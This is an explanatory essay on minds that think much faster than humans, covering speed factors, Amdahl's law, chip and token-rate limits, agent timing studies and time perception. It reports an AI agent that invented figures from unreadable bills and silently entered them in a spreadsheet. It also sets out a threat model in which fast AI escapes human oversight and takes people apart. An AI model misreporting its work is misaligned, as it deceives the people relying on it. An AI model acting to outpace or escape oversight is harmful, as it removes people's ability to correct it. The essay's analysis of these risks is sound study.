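# Minds that think much faster than humans: slow-motion perception, parallel work and the limits of human oversight

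## The idea of a mind that thinks much faster than ours

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that has ordinary human abilities but works much faster than a human. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the simplest example is a computer simulation of a human brain that runs thousands of times faster than the original. Such a mind could think only what a person could also think, but it could get through years of work in an afternoon. It interests people who study the risks of AI because it seems that it could be dangerous even without exceptional intelligence. If it could think for months between one human sentence and the next, people might lose the ability to supervise it.

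In 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch described a quick way to explain the dangers of AI, which he had by then been explaining to people inside and outside universities for about twelve years. His listeners tended to ask for one story of how AI goes wrong. When he gave them one, they thought of a way to avert it and stopped worrying until he gave them another. So he began opening with a more general argument. He points out that transistors switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire, shows a slow-motion film of people on a station platform, and asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people do. That year would be like 10 million years for the machines. Humans would be nearly motionless by comparison, like plants or rocks, and the machines could take them apart for fuel or carbon.

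Critch reported trying the comparison, in which people beside a fast AI are like plants beside people, on about 30 people, roughly half of whom saw the film. All of them seemed to him more thoughtful afterwards, and those who had watched the film spent considerably longer thinking up their own ways for things to go wrong. This is weak evidence because Critch was judging reactions to his own argument, and it bears on whether the picture is persuasive, not whether it is accurate. The film at most helps to explain why people might be too slow to stop an AI from taking them apart, and it gives no reason why an AI would want to.

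Critch said the film was slowed down 100 times, but one of his readers worked out that the figure was nearer 26, because the artist, Adam Magyar, shot it at 1,300 frames a second and it plays at 50. The train Magyar filmed from takes about two minutes of screen time to stop, which means a believable 4.6 seconds of real braking at 26 times, but only 1.2 seconds at 100. Both slowdowns are far smaller than a factor of 10 million, which would stretch the same 4.6 seconds to almost a year and a half. Other readers doubted that a whole working mind could ever run anywhere near 10 million times faster, or that the physical world would keep up with it, though one of them thought the argument mostly held at a factor of 100.

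### Von Baer's creatures and Bostrom's teacup

The thought experiment is much older than the computer. In *Reden* (1864), a volume of his addresses, Karl Ernst von Baer, a founder of embryology, printed a lecture on which conception of living nature is right. He held that no living thing stays as it is, and that living things only seem to last because people measure them on too small a scale. To help his audience set that scale aside, he imagined human beings who perceived time at other rates. Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time* describes two of them, a Millennium Man who watches mountains rise and fall like waves, and a Minute Man whose whole life takes about forty minutes, which is roughly eighty years divided by a million.

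Psychologists know the idea mainly from William James. *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) imagines a creature that can distinctly notice 10,000 events in a second, where a person notices barely 10. If its life held as many impressions as a human life, it would live a thousandth as long, which is less than a month. A creature born in winter would have to take summer on trust, as people now take the heat of the Carboniferous era. Animals would move too slowly for it to see the motion, so it would have to infer it, and the sun would seem to stand still. James then imagines the reverse, a being with a thousandth of our sensations in a given time and a thousand times our lifespan. It would see mushrooms appear from nowhere and the sun cross the sky like a meteor, with a trail of fire behind it. James adds that winters and summers would pass like quarters of an hour, but this is a miscalculation,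 since a season divided by a thousand is about two hours.

Von Baer's fast creature dies sooner than others, so it gets the same number of impressions in its lifetime and gains no advantage from its speed. Modern versions of the story drop this condition. A machine need not die sooner, and one that noticed a thousand times as much as a person for eighty years would collect 80,000 years' worth of impressions, and this surplus is what makes Critch's picture alarming.

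James also saw that how the world would feel depends on how quickly a mind's impressions fade, as well as on how many events it notices per second. The "now" that people experience is a stretch of several seconds, in which the last few sounds or movements still linger. If a mind noticed ten times as many events per second and its impressions also faded ten times as fast, its "now" would feel as long as before but hold only a tenth as much of what was happening outside. A speaker with such a mind would have to deliberately recall the beginning of a sentence before reaching the end. James compares this to looking through a microscope, where fewer things fit into the field of view and each takes up more of it.

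Most people now know the idea in the form Bostrom gave it. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines a simulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a human friend drops a teacup, the fast mind watches it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The figures for work are about right. An afternoon of four or five hours, multiplied by 10,000, is about five years, and a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. The time given for the teacup is a little too long. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 minutes for a mind at 10,000 times human speed. For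 the fall to last three hours, the cup would have to drop from a height of nearly six metres.

Speed superintelligence is one of three kinds that Bostrom distinguishes. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* describes it as a typical human mind running faster. EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* defines the second kind as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a mind that works at least as fast as a person's and is qualitatively much more intelligent. People usually compare this difference in intelligence to the one between humans and other animals, since no amount of extra time would let a dog follow a proof. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually build the others, so they might all accomplish the same things in the long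 run, but they suit different tasks in the short run.

### Converting clock time into thinking time

Claims about fast minds are easier to compare with a single number, the speed factor k, which is how many times faster than a human a mind goes through the same steps of thought. Multiplying by k turns clock time into subjective time, the amount of thinking that the mind fits into the interval, in human-equivalent hours or years:

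subjective time = k × clock time

| Speed factor (k) | One second becomes | One day becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 27 years |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 2,700 years |
| 10 million | 116 days | 27,000 years |

The days and years in the table include no sleep. A machine with k = 10 does 240 hours of thinking in a day, and a person with a forty-hour job would need six weeks to do as much. Even the speedup in the top row of the table would matter a great deal in an office.

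"Subjective" here refers to an amount of thinking and does not imply that the machine feels anything. The factor k also assumes that the machine and the human go through the same steps, which is true by construction for a simulated brain. A system that reaches the same answers by a different route may be a thousand times faster at one task and slower at another, so no single k describes it. The figure of 10 million is also weak because it compares a single transistor with a single neuron, while a mind is a very large number of either working together.

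Speed is always relative. As the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg remarks, nothing would change if everything sped up equally. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), he describes speeding up as more events of one kind happening for each event of another. Minds that all ran at k = 10,000 would seem to one another to run at normal speed, and only their dealings with people, machinery and the weather would seem slow.

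### Finishing sooner and finishing more

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter where Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, says that a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. People easily confuse baking a cake faster with baking more cakes, and a few invented figures help to distinguish them.

Suppose a cake takes two hours to make: 20 minutes to mix, 40 to bake, 50 to cool and 10 to ice. The two hours from the order to the finished cake are the latency. Throughput is the number of cakes the bakery finishes in a day. If the owner hires nine more bakers and buys nine more ovens, throughput rises tenfold, but a customer who wants one cake still waits two hours. Putting all ten bakers on that cake wouldn't help much, because the steps are serial, meaning that each can begin only after the previous one ends.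 If the bakery instead had one baker who worked ten times faster, mixing would take 2 minutes and icing would take 1. Baking and cooling would still take 90 minutes, so the cake would be ready in 93 minutes instead of 120, which is only about 1.3 times faster.

Thinking also has serial steps, though how many depends on the problem. Sandberg gives adding up a list as an example of work that divides well. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to sum 1,024 numbers, but enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. His example of work that does not divide is calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, because each step needs the positions from the step before. A faster processor speeds up both calculations, but extra processors help little with the second.

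*Superintelligence 5* concludes that whatever a collective can do, a comparably powerful fast mind can do at least as well. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. A possible exception is that a group brings together different knowledge and approaches, though the notes suggest that a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. That seems right for knowledge, which a fast mind has time to acquire, but less obviously right for points of view. People who have thought about a problem in one way for years find it hard to start again in another, and more years of thinking may not change that.

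The general rule behind the fast baker's disappointing result is Amdahl's law. If p is the share of a job that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes, then

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the cake, p is 30 minutes out of 120, or 0.25, and s is 10, which gives 1.29. The formula is modern, but the idea comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who stated it without an equation, as Hill and Marty (2007) point out in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the fashion for building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to be serial. Amdahl thought designers might halve it but were unlikely to cut it to a third. That would leave between a seventh and a fifth of the original work serial, so extra processors could never make the whole more than five to seven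 times faster.

Suppose 10% of a 100-hour job does not speed up. If the other 90 hours of work go ten times faster, the job takes 19 hours. If they go 100 times faster, it takes 10.9 hours. At Critch's 10 million, they shrink to about three hundredths of a second, and the job takes 10 hours. Raising k from 100 to 10 million therefore saves less than an hour. However fast that work goes, the gain for the whole job can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which here is 10. For any job to finish a thousand times sooner, at least 99.9% of it has to speed up, so the share of a task that speeds up can matter far more than the exact value of k.

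Defenders of fast minds can object that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observes that the serial share of a problem can become negligible as the problem grows. A fast mind could likewise choose jobs that consist almost entirely of thought. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a related case, a room from a Japanese cartoon in which time runs faster than it does outside. The essay finds surprisingly few uses for such a room, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because of the drawbacks for a human being who stays there. It argues that most of these drawbacks would not apply to a simulated brain, or that the brain could find ways around them, so the room's limited usefulness is no reason to dismiss fast machines.

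### Four claims in one picture

Critch's statues on the platform combine four claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

One claim is that machines can think very fast, in the sense of having a large k. Fast components do not guarantee this. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptic's talk from 2016, argues against the case for worrying about AI premise by premise. It distinguishes the possibility of much faster hardware from the assumption that an artificial mind would run on that hardware's timescale of microseconds rather than on a human timescale.

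A fast thinker might not see the world in slow motion, because how finely an observer divides events evidently depends on the sense organ as well as the mind. In James's figures for human beings, the physiologist Sigmund Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they came about a five-hundredth of a second apart, but he could not see two neighboring sparks as successive when the gap was below 0.044 seconds. His ear was about twenty times finer than his eye, though he presumably thought at the same speed whichever he was using.

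One of Critch's readers imagined a fast mind telephoning thousands of people at once and giving each of them its full attention. A mind with k = 1,000 could manage a thousand calls by switching between them, but each caller would then get thought at the ordinary human rate. It could not also use that speed to spend an hour of subjective time considering each sentence before speaking. A thousand copies running at human speed could handle the calls equally well, so the ability to do many things at once is poor evidence of fast thought.

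The last claim, which makes the others important, is that people could not oversee a mind like this. Oversight means watching what a system does, judging it, and being able to stop or correct it in time. Sandberg describes two direct ways of losing that ability. The people in charge cannot follow the state of the system quickly enough, or they cannot work out quickly enough what to do about it. Suppose noticing a problem and stopping it takes ten minutes. A mind with k = 10,000 has 69 days of thinking in that time. How much it can do in those ten minutes depends on how it is connected to the world. It may have placed a very large number of orders if it is connected to a stock exchange, but if it can act only by post, even its first letter will not have arrived.

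## How much faster than a brain a machine can think

The usual argument for a very large speed factor compares the smallest working parts of a brain and a computer. A neuron signals by firing, or sending a short electrical pulse called a spike along its fibre, and rarely does so more than about a hundred times a second. A transistor, the microscopic switch that computer chips are built from, can turn on and off billions of times a second. One billion divided by one hundred is 10 million, the factor Critch used.

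Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a more cautious version of the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike. For a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, the sum is:

k = cycles per second / (cycles per spike × spikes per second) = 1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

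Yudkowsky and Soares explain the allowance of 1,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The simplest electronic brain would record only which neurons are firing at each moment, and fixed circuits would work out which ones fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, since real spikes vary in how they rise and fade, and that it could not learn, because its rules would be part of the wiring. So they imagine that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron and must change state 1,000 times in sequence during every spike. This allowance covers only passing on a spike, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many steps that computation takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would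 be surprised if the shortest possible version needed well over 1,000 in sequence.

That guess matters a lot because k is inversely proportional to the number of cycles per spike. At 100,000 cycles per spike, k would be 100, and at 10 million the machine would only match the brain's speed. k also depends on the firing rate. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, and assuming that the brain works at 1,000 steps a second reduces k from 10,000 to 1,000.

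### Why a chip's clock is a poor guide

An AI chip can do almost nothing useful in a single tick of its clock. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, examined the delays on the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The basic operation of a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies and adds up grids of numbers. Even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to keep the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds.

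A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a typical model of the time passed its numbers through about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications per layer, and each multiplication could start only after the previous one finished. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times per token. The chip can serve many other people in the same 20 milliseconds, but it cannot give any one of them an answer sooner, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

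Erdil concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By his estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 20 watts of power, and an H100, the A100's successor, uses 700 watts to do about as many. A model needed at most 10^12 operations per token, so the same computing power as a brain's could produce at least 1,000 tokens a second. He thought it made more sense to compare the total computation done by people and machines.

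Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second reflects how companies ran GPUs in 2024, not a physical limit. If the same 200 multiplications were small enough to take the minimum 4.5 microseconds each, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second, though most of the chip would sit idle. Erdil also called 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed", but it is about 37 words a second, and most people read about four.

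### Steps in a row and steps in total

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation drew similar criticism in 2025. Some critics thought 1,000 transistor operations per spike was far too low an estimate and did not rule out billions. A neuron receives signals through thousands of connections, and imitating each connection takes at least one multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors.

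Defenders of the calculation replied that most of these operations can happen at the same time, and that only those that must happen in sequence limit speed. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs. With enough circuits, a machine can do all the multiplications at once, in about eight clock cycles, and then add the results in pairs over ten rounds, as in Sandberg's example of the long list. If each round of addition also takes eight cycles, the whole job takes 88, well under the 1,000 allowed. A real neuron surely does more than this, but it would have to do over ten times as much *in sequence* to cast doubt on the estimate of 10,000.

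I think the defenders are right about what is possible, and Erdil is right about what GPUs do. A GPU reuses the same circuits for many connections in a model instead of having a separate circuit for each, so it performs many operations one after another that could in principle happen at the same time.

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models, commenting on Erdil's post, estimated what it would take to give every connection in a model its own circuit. A model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The engineer put the brain's rate at 1,000 steps a second, which allows about 187 layers of neurons to run in an ordinary human reaction time. Running those layers a million times faster, at ten clock cycles per layer, would require a clock speed of 10 billion cycles a second. At the H100's actual clock speed, the speedup k would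 be about 175,000. The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine, because companies can earn much more by using the same silicon to run slower systems that share it.

### Heat, distance and memory

Another argument for the figure of 10,000 is based on energy. The brain has to run on about 20 watts, which evolution seems to have spread across a huge number of slow parts. Chips use far more power per cubic centimetre, roughly 10,000 times as much by one very rough estimate. The match with the clock-speed calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because power density shows how much activity a material can sustain but not how much a thought requires.

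All that power also turns into heat. By Erdil's figures, a machine that did a brain's work on H100s would draw 700 watts at k = 1 and 7 megawatts at k = 10,000. Even if it were as efficient as a brain, it would draw 200 kilowatts at the higher speed. A data centre can supply either amount, but hot chips need room for cooling, and spreading them out means signals have further to travel.

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres a second. A machine as long as a brain, about 15 centimetres, could therefore send a message from end to end 2 million times faster than a brain can. A machine 150 metres long could do so only 2,000 times faster. These limits are somewhat too strict, since many of the brain's fibres are much slower than 100 metres a second, but they show why a very fast mind would have to be compact.

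Another comment on Erdil's post applied this to the engineer's proposal. A flat chip with 10^15 multipliers, about one for each connection in the human brain on a high estimate, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the parts of the chip could synchronise at most 300,000 times a second, 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as a single chip. Thousands of smaller chips, joined by optical links, could each handle part of one layer, so most messages would travel only a short distance. But a result would still have to pass through every layer before the next step of thought could begin.

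Moving data out of memory is often the tightest limit on speed in the machines that companies run. Cerebras (2026), a chip maker, explains why in an account of its own hardware. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A GPU keeps them on separate memory chips and must fetch them repeatedly as the model writes. Engineers can split the model among more GPUs, but these have to synchronise after every layer, and past a certain point each extra GPU makes a single answer slower. Cerebras instead makes one processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips, and puts 44 gigabytes of memory beside the circuits that use it. By its figures, the processor can read all that memory in about 2 microseconds.

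### Token rates in late 2026

Most people who use a frontier model still get tokens at about the rate Erdil calculated. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of independent measurements, lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62 for an Anthropic model released that month. Chips have improved a good deal since the A100, so developers have presumably used the gains to run larger models and serve more customers.

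Customers can pay for more speed. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode costs twice the standard price and delivers about 84 tokens a second on live traffic through Vercel's service, according to Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*. Cerebras wafers allow a much bigger increase. OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that selected customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, on this hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras reports that the model and its weights are unchanged.

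Smaller models run even faster. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Cerebras ran an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights at about 3,000 tokens a second. The start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second by building a model's weights permanently into a chip. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the demonstration so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot. That model dates from 2024, has only 8 billion weights, and runs in a heavily compressed form. A simulation described in The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* suggests that many such chips together could run a model with 671 billion weights at about 12,000 tokens a second, but nobody has yet shown this on real hardware.

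People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, or 2.5 and 4 words a second. At three quarters of a word per token, the machine rates compare as follows:

| System | Tokens per second | Words per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 35 | 14 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 47 | 19 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 63 | 25 | 16 |
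| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 560 | 225 | 140 |
| Open 120-billion-weight model on Cerebras | 3,000 | 2,250 | 900 | 560 |
| Taalas chip, 8-billion-weight model | 17,000 | 12,750 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

The developer Alderson estimates in *Speed vs intelligence* that he can keep up with about 100 tokens a second by skimming. That would be about 75 words a second in ordinary prose, so he must be skipping most of them.

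### A token is not a thought

None of the multiples in the table is a value of k, because speech shows only part of what a person's brain does in a second, and a model may need many tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches at a glance. Current models write much of their reasoning out of the user's sight before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting and about 3 seconds at its lowest. At 45 tokens a second, 200 seconds is enough for about 9,000 tokens, or nearly 7,000 words of reasoning. Across the company's test tasks, the highest setting takes 19.2 minutes per task and the lowest takes 3.1, although tokens arrive at almost the same rate in both. The highest setting scores 57 on the company's intelligence index, and the lowest scores 43.

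The speed factor also varies enormously with the task. A comment under Erdil's post estimated that computers multiply whole numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people, but write text only about 20 times faster than a person typing quickly. Machines can also be slower than people at tasks they do well. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play like the best humans only if they had far more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at a normal pace, but it needed a supercomputer to do so.

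Writing tokens faster speeds up only part of a job, because an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, also has to run programs, open files and wait for other software. Cerebras found that Ultrafast completed a sample of professional tasks, including legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster than the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult exam questions, which are nearly all thinking, it was 6.9 times faster. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing them took about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks. Instant tokens would then have made that work only about 8.7 times faster.

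Cerebras's comparison with a rival model gave a similar result. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Ultrafast answered 2,500 exam questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to reach comparable accuracy. Ultrafast wrote tokens about 11 times faster but finished the exam only 7 times faster. The company tested its own product, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, though it had little reason to understate the gain.

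### Timing agents and people on the same work

Timing people and machines on the same job is the best way to compare their speeds without arguing about neurons and tokens. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, using 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 people in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. Four agent systems did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with each of two language models.

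On tasks that both a human and an agent completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times as fast. Counting the failures hardly changes the figure. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. Some failures were easy to miss. One agent that could not read the figures in photographed bills made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and repair the results. Those who used AI only for particular steps worked 24.3% faster.

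The agents' speed seems to have come largely from taking fewer actions. In the recordings, they took 96.4% fewer actions than people on the tasks that both completed, or about one for every 28. Since they were only 8.5 times faster overall, each of their actions took about three times as long as a human one. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues recorded human actions in finer detail, but it fits how the agents worked. They wrote programs for nearly everything, even design work, which people did by clicking and dragging. An agent that replaces a hundred mouse clicks with one script saves time by taking fewer steps, so we can infer little about k from its speed.

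Agents have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6% of a set of computer-use tasks, at about 40 minutes each in a simulation of realistic delays. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7%, at about 75 minutes each. The poor quality that Wang and colleagues found in 2025 therefore doesn't show how well agents perform now. However, OpenAI's figures don't include human times, so they can't be used to update the ratio of 8.5.

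### What k could be

The measurements suggest that models do whole pieces of office work around 10 times faster than humans. If the 5.6-fold gain from Ultrafast carried over to the tasks that Wang and colleagues timed, the ratio would be nearer 50, but this is only a rough guide because it multiplies results from different models and tasks. Frontier models produce text at between 10 and a few hundred times human speed. They now seem to be 10 to 100 times faster than humans at work that consists mostly of thinking. The factor is much higher for narrow jobs like arithmetic and lower when a model has to reason at length about something people find easy.

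Physics allows much greater speedups. Today's transistors are good enough for a k of 10,000 if 1,000 steps in a row are enough for each spike, and a compact machine with a circuit for every connection might reach several hundred thousand or a million. Critch's figure of 10 million is much harder to defend, because at a billion cycles a second it leaves only one cycle for each spike, less than a single multiplication takes. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes thought running "millions or billions" of times faster than ours, but the comparison with transistors doesn't support the upper end of that range. A factor of a billion would require 100 billion steps a second, and no processor's clock runs that fast.

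For speedups between 100 and 10,000 times, the main obstacle is the cost of devoting so much hardware to one train of thought, and the price of modest speedups has been falling. In February 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Claude* that Anthropic charged six times the normal rate to run Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a speedup of up to 2.5 times on a more capable model cost twice the normal rate.

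## Whether a faster mind would see events in slow motion

A slow-motion film of a hummingbird shows its wings clearly because the camera took more pictures per second. If someone films the bird at an ordinary rate and plays the film at a tenth of the speed, the wings are still a blur, which stays on the screen longer. A fast mind could have the same problem. Bostrom's simulated brain has over an hour to think while a teacup falls, but what it sees in that time depends on the images it gets from its eyes.

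A mind experiences real slow motion only if its senses sample the world more often, it can tell apart events that are closer together in time (an ability called temporal resolution), and the events feel longer to it. A mind could have any of these without the others or without faster thought, although people tend to assume that faster thought brings all three.

### How finely animals divide time

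The usual test of temporal resolution in vision uses a flashing light. As the flashes get faster, they eventually merge and the light looks steady. The rate at which this happens, the critical flicker fusion frequency, is about 60 flashes a second (60 hertz) for humans. In *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013), Healy, McNally and colleagues collected measurements of this rate for 34 vertebrate species. Some came from behavioural tests, such as one in which chickens earned food by telling a flickering window from a steady one. Others came from electrodes that recorded the retina's response.

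| Species | Body mass | Flicker fusion (hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 354 kg | 15 |
| Cat | 3 kg | 55 |
| Human | 67 kg | 60 |
| Dog | 14 kg | 80 |
| Rhesus macaque | 8 kg | 95 |
| Pigeon | 315 g | 100 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 216 g | 120 |

Small animals and animals with fast metabolisms tended to see faster flicker. In the best-fitting statistical model, an extra 10 kilograms of body mass went with a flicker limit about 2 hertz lower, and a tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram went with a limit about 13 hertz higher. Light made a bigger difference, with species active in dim conditions scoring 41 hertz lower than otherwise similar species active in bright light. Healy and colleagues suggest that fast vision uses a lot of energy, and that a heavy animal cannot turn quickly enough to make use of it. Some large hunters still spend energy on faster vision. Swordfish,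 for example, warm their eyes, which lets them follow faster changes.

The model leaves a good deal unexplained. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, Boström and colleagues (2016) applied it to the pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating bird. It predicted 95 hertz, but the bird's real figure is about 146. The known extremes are much further apart. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a 2022 systematic review, gives 0.57 hertz for a snail and 300 to 500 for a beetle, though the beetle's figure is doubtful and comes from a pit organ instead of an eye.

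Flicker fusion evidently has little to do with how well an animal thinks, since dogs and macaques both have higher thresholds than humans. The differences between species are also tiny compared with the speed factors in the previous section. Flies, with some of the fastest eyes known, reach about 350 hertz, six times the human figure. A mind that saw the world slowed down 10,000 times, in as much detail as people see it now, would need 600,000 hertz.

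### Frightened people in free fall

People who have been in car crashes often report that time slowed down. If their vision really sped up, they should have been able to see things that are normally too quick for them. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested this by dropping volunteers from a tower at an amusement park in Dallas. The volunteers fell backwards for 31 metres and landed in a net after 2.49 seconds.

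Each volunteer wore a small display on the forearm that alternated between a random two-digit number and its negative image. The number is easy to read when the images alternate slowly, but they merge into a uniform glow as the rate increases. The researchers found the rate at which each person could no longer read the digits. They then made the display slightly faster, shortening each cycle by 6 milliseconds, and asked the volunteers to read the number as they fell.

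Seven volunteers also used a stopwatch to show how long the fall seemed to last. Before jumping, they watched someone else fall and gave an average of 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, they gave 2.96 seconds, 36% more. If their vision had also sped up by 36%, they should have scored about 79% on the digit test. Their scores were far lower, and no better than those of people who took the test on the ground.

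Stetson and colleagues concluded that fear had lengthened the memory of the fall, perhaps because the brain stores frightening events in more detail. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* (2020), by the philosopher Jason Schukraft, describes a related experiment in which an unexpected picture interrupts a series of identical ones and seems to last longer than the others. But a sound played at the same time does not drop in pitch the way it would in a slowed-down film, and a flickering light does not appear to flicker more slowly.

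The free-fall experiment was small, and Schukraft points out that the volunteers knew they were safe. He also cites a study with a different result. Just before people made a quick reaching movement, flicker looked slower to them and they picked out more letters from a rapid series. So human vision may speed up a little in some circumstances, even if it doesn't during a fall.

Vision can also stay the same while thought speeds up. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible causes of the feeling that time has slowed: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes those samples faster, or memory stores them more densely. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips favour faster processing. The results of the digit test do not rule this out, because a person whose thoughts were racing would still have read the digits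 with ordinary eyesight.

A much faster brain would get only a little more visual information from the same eyes. Stetson and colleagues note that nerve cells in a cat's retina can follow about 95 to 120 flashes a second, which suggests that the usual limit on seeing flicker lies in the brain. If human retinas are similar, speeding up the brain might double its temporal resolution. After that the retina would be the limit, so raising k from 10 to 10,000 would make no difference.

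### Whether a faster mind lives through more time

How long an event would feel to a faster mind matters mainly for ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a conscious simulated brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, so that one second outside gives it 17 minutes. If it were sentenced to four years in prison, it would experience 4,000 years if the sentence were measured in calendar time, but would be released after a day and a half if the sentence were measured in its subjective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that subjective time is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters morally, but they state this as a principle and do not argue for it.

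The best argument that a faster mind would see events in slow motion comes from an opponent of the view. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the brain of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her life on computers of different speeds. One simulation takes decades and another less than an hour. If simulations can be conscious, each goes through the same experiences in the same order, and nothing within them could reveal how fast the computer is running. It is hard to believe that the fast Simone has had less joy or pain than the slow one. But if she has had just as much, she must have had a lifetime of experience in less than an hour.

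Mogensen argues that one experience can be better or worse than another even if the people having them could not tell them apart. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for either one second or two. Each moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one that the mind could not tell apart from it, but two seconds of pain is surely worse than one.

This example weakens the Simone argument less than it seems. If the mind runs on a computer at a fixed speed, the longer pain takes twice as many steps of computation, so someone who measures experience in steps would also call it worse. But the fast and slow Simones go through the same number of steps. A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper. Lowering a processor's clock speed only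 lengthens the pauses between steps, and the reader thought such a pause mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness. Mogensen's general answer to arguments from computation is that a list of steps cannot fully describe conscious experience, because experience happens in time and the list leaves time out.

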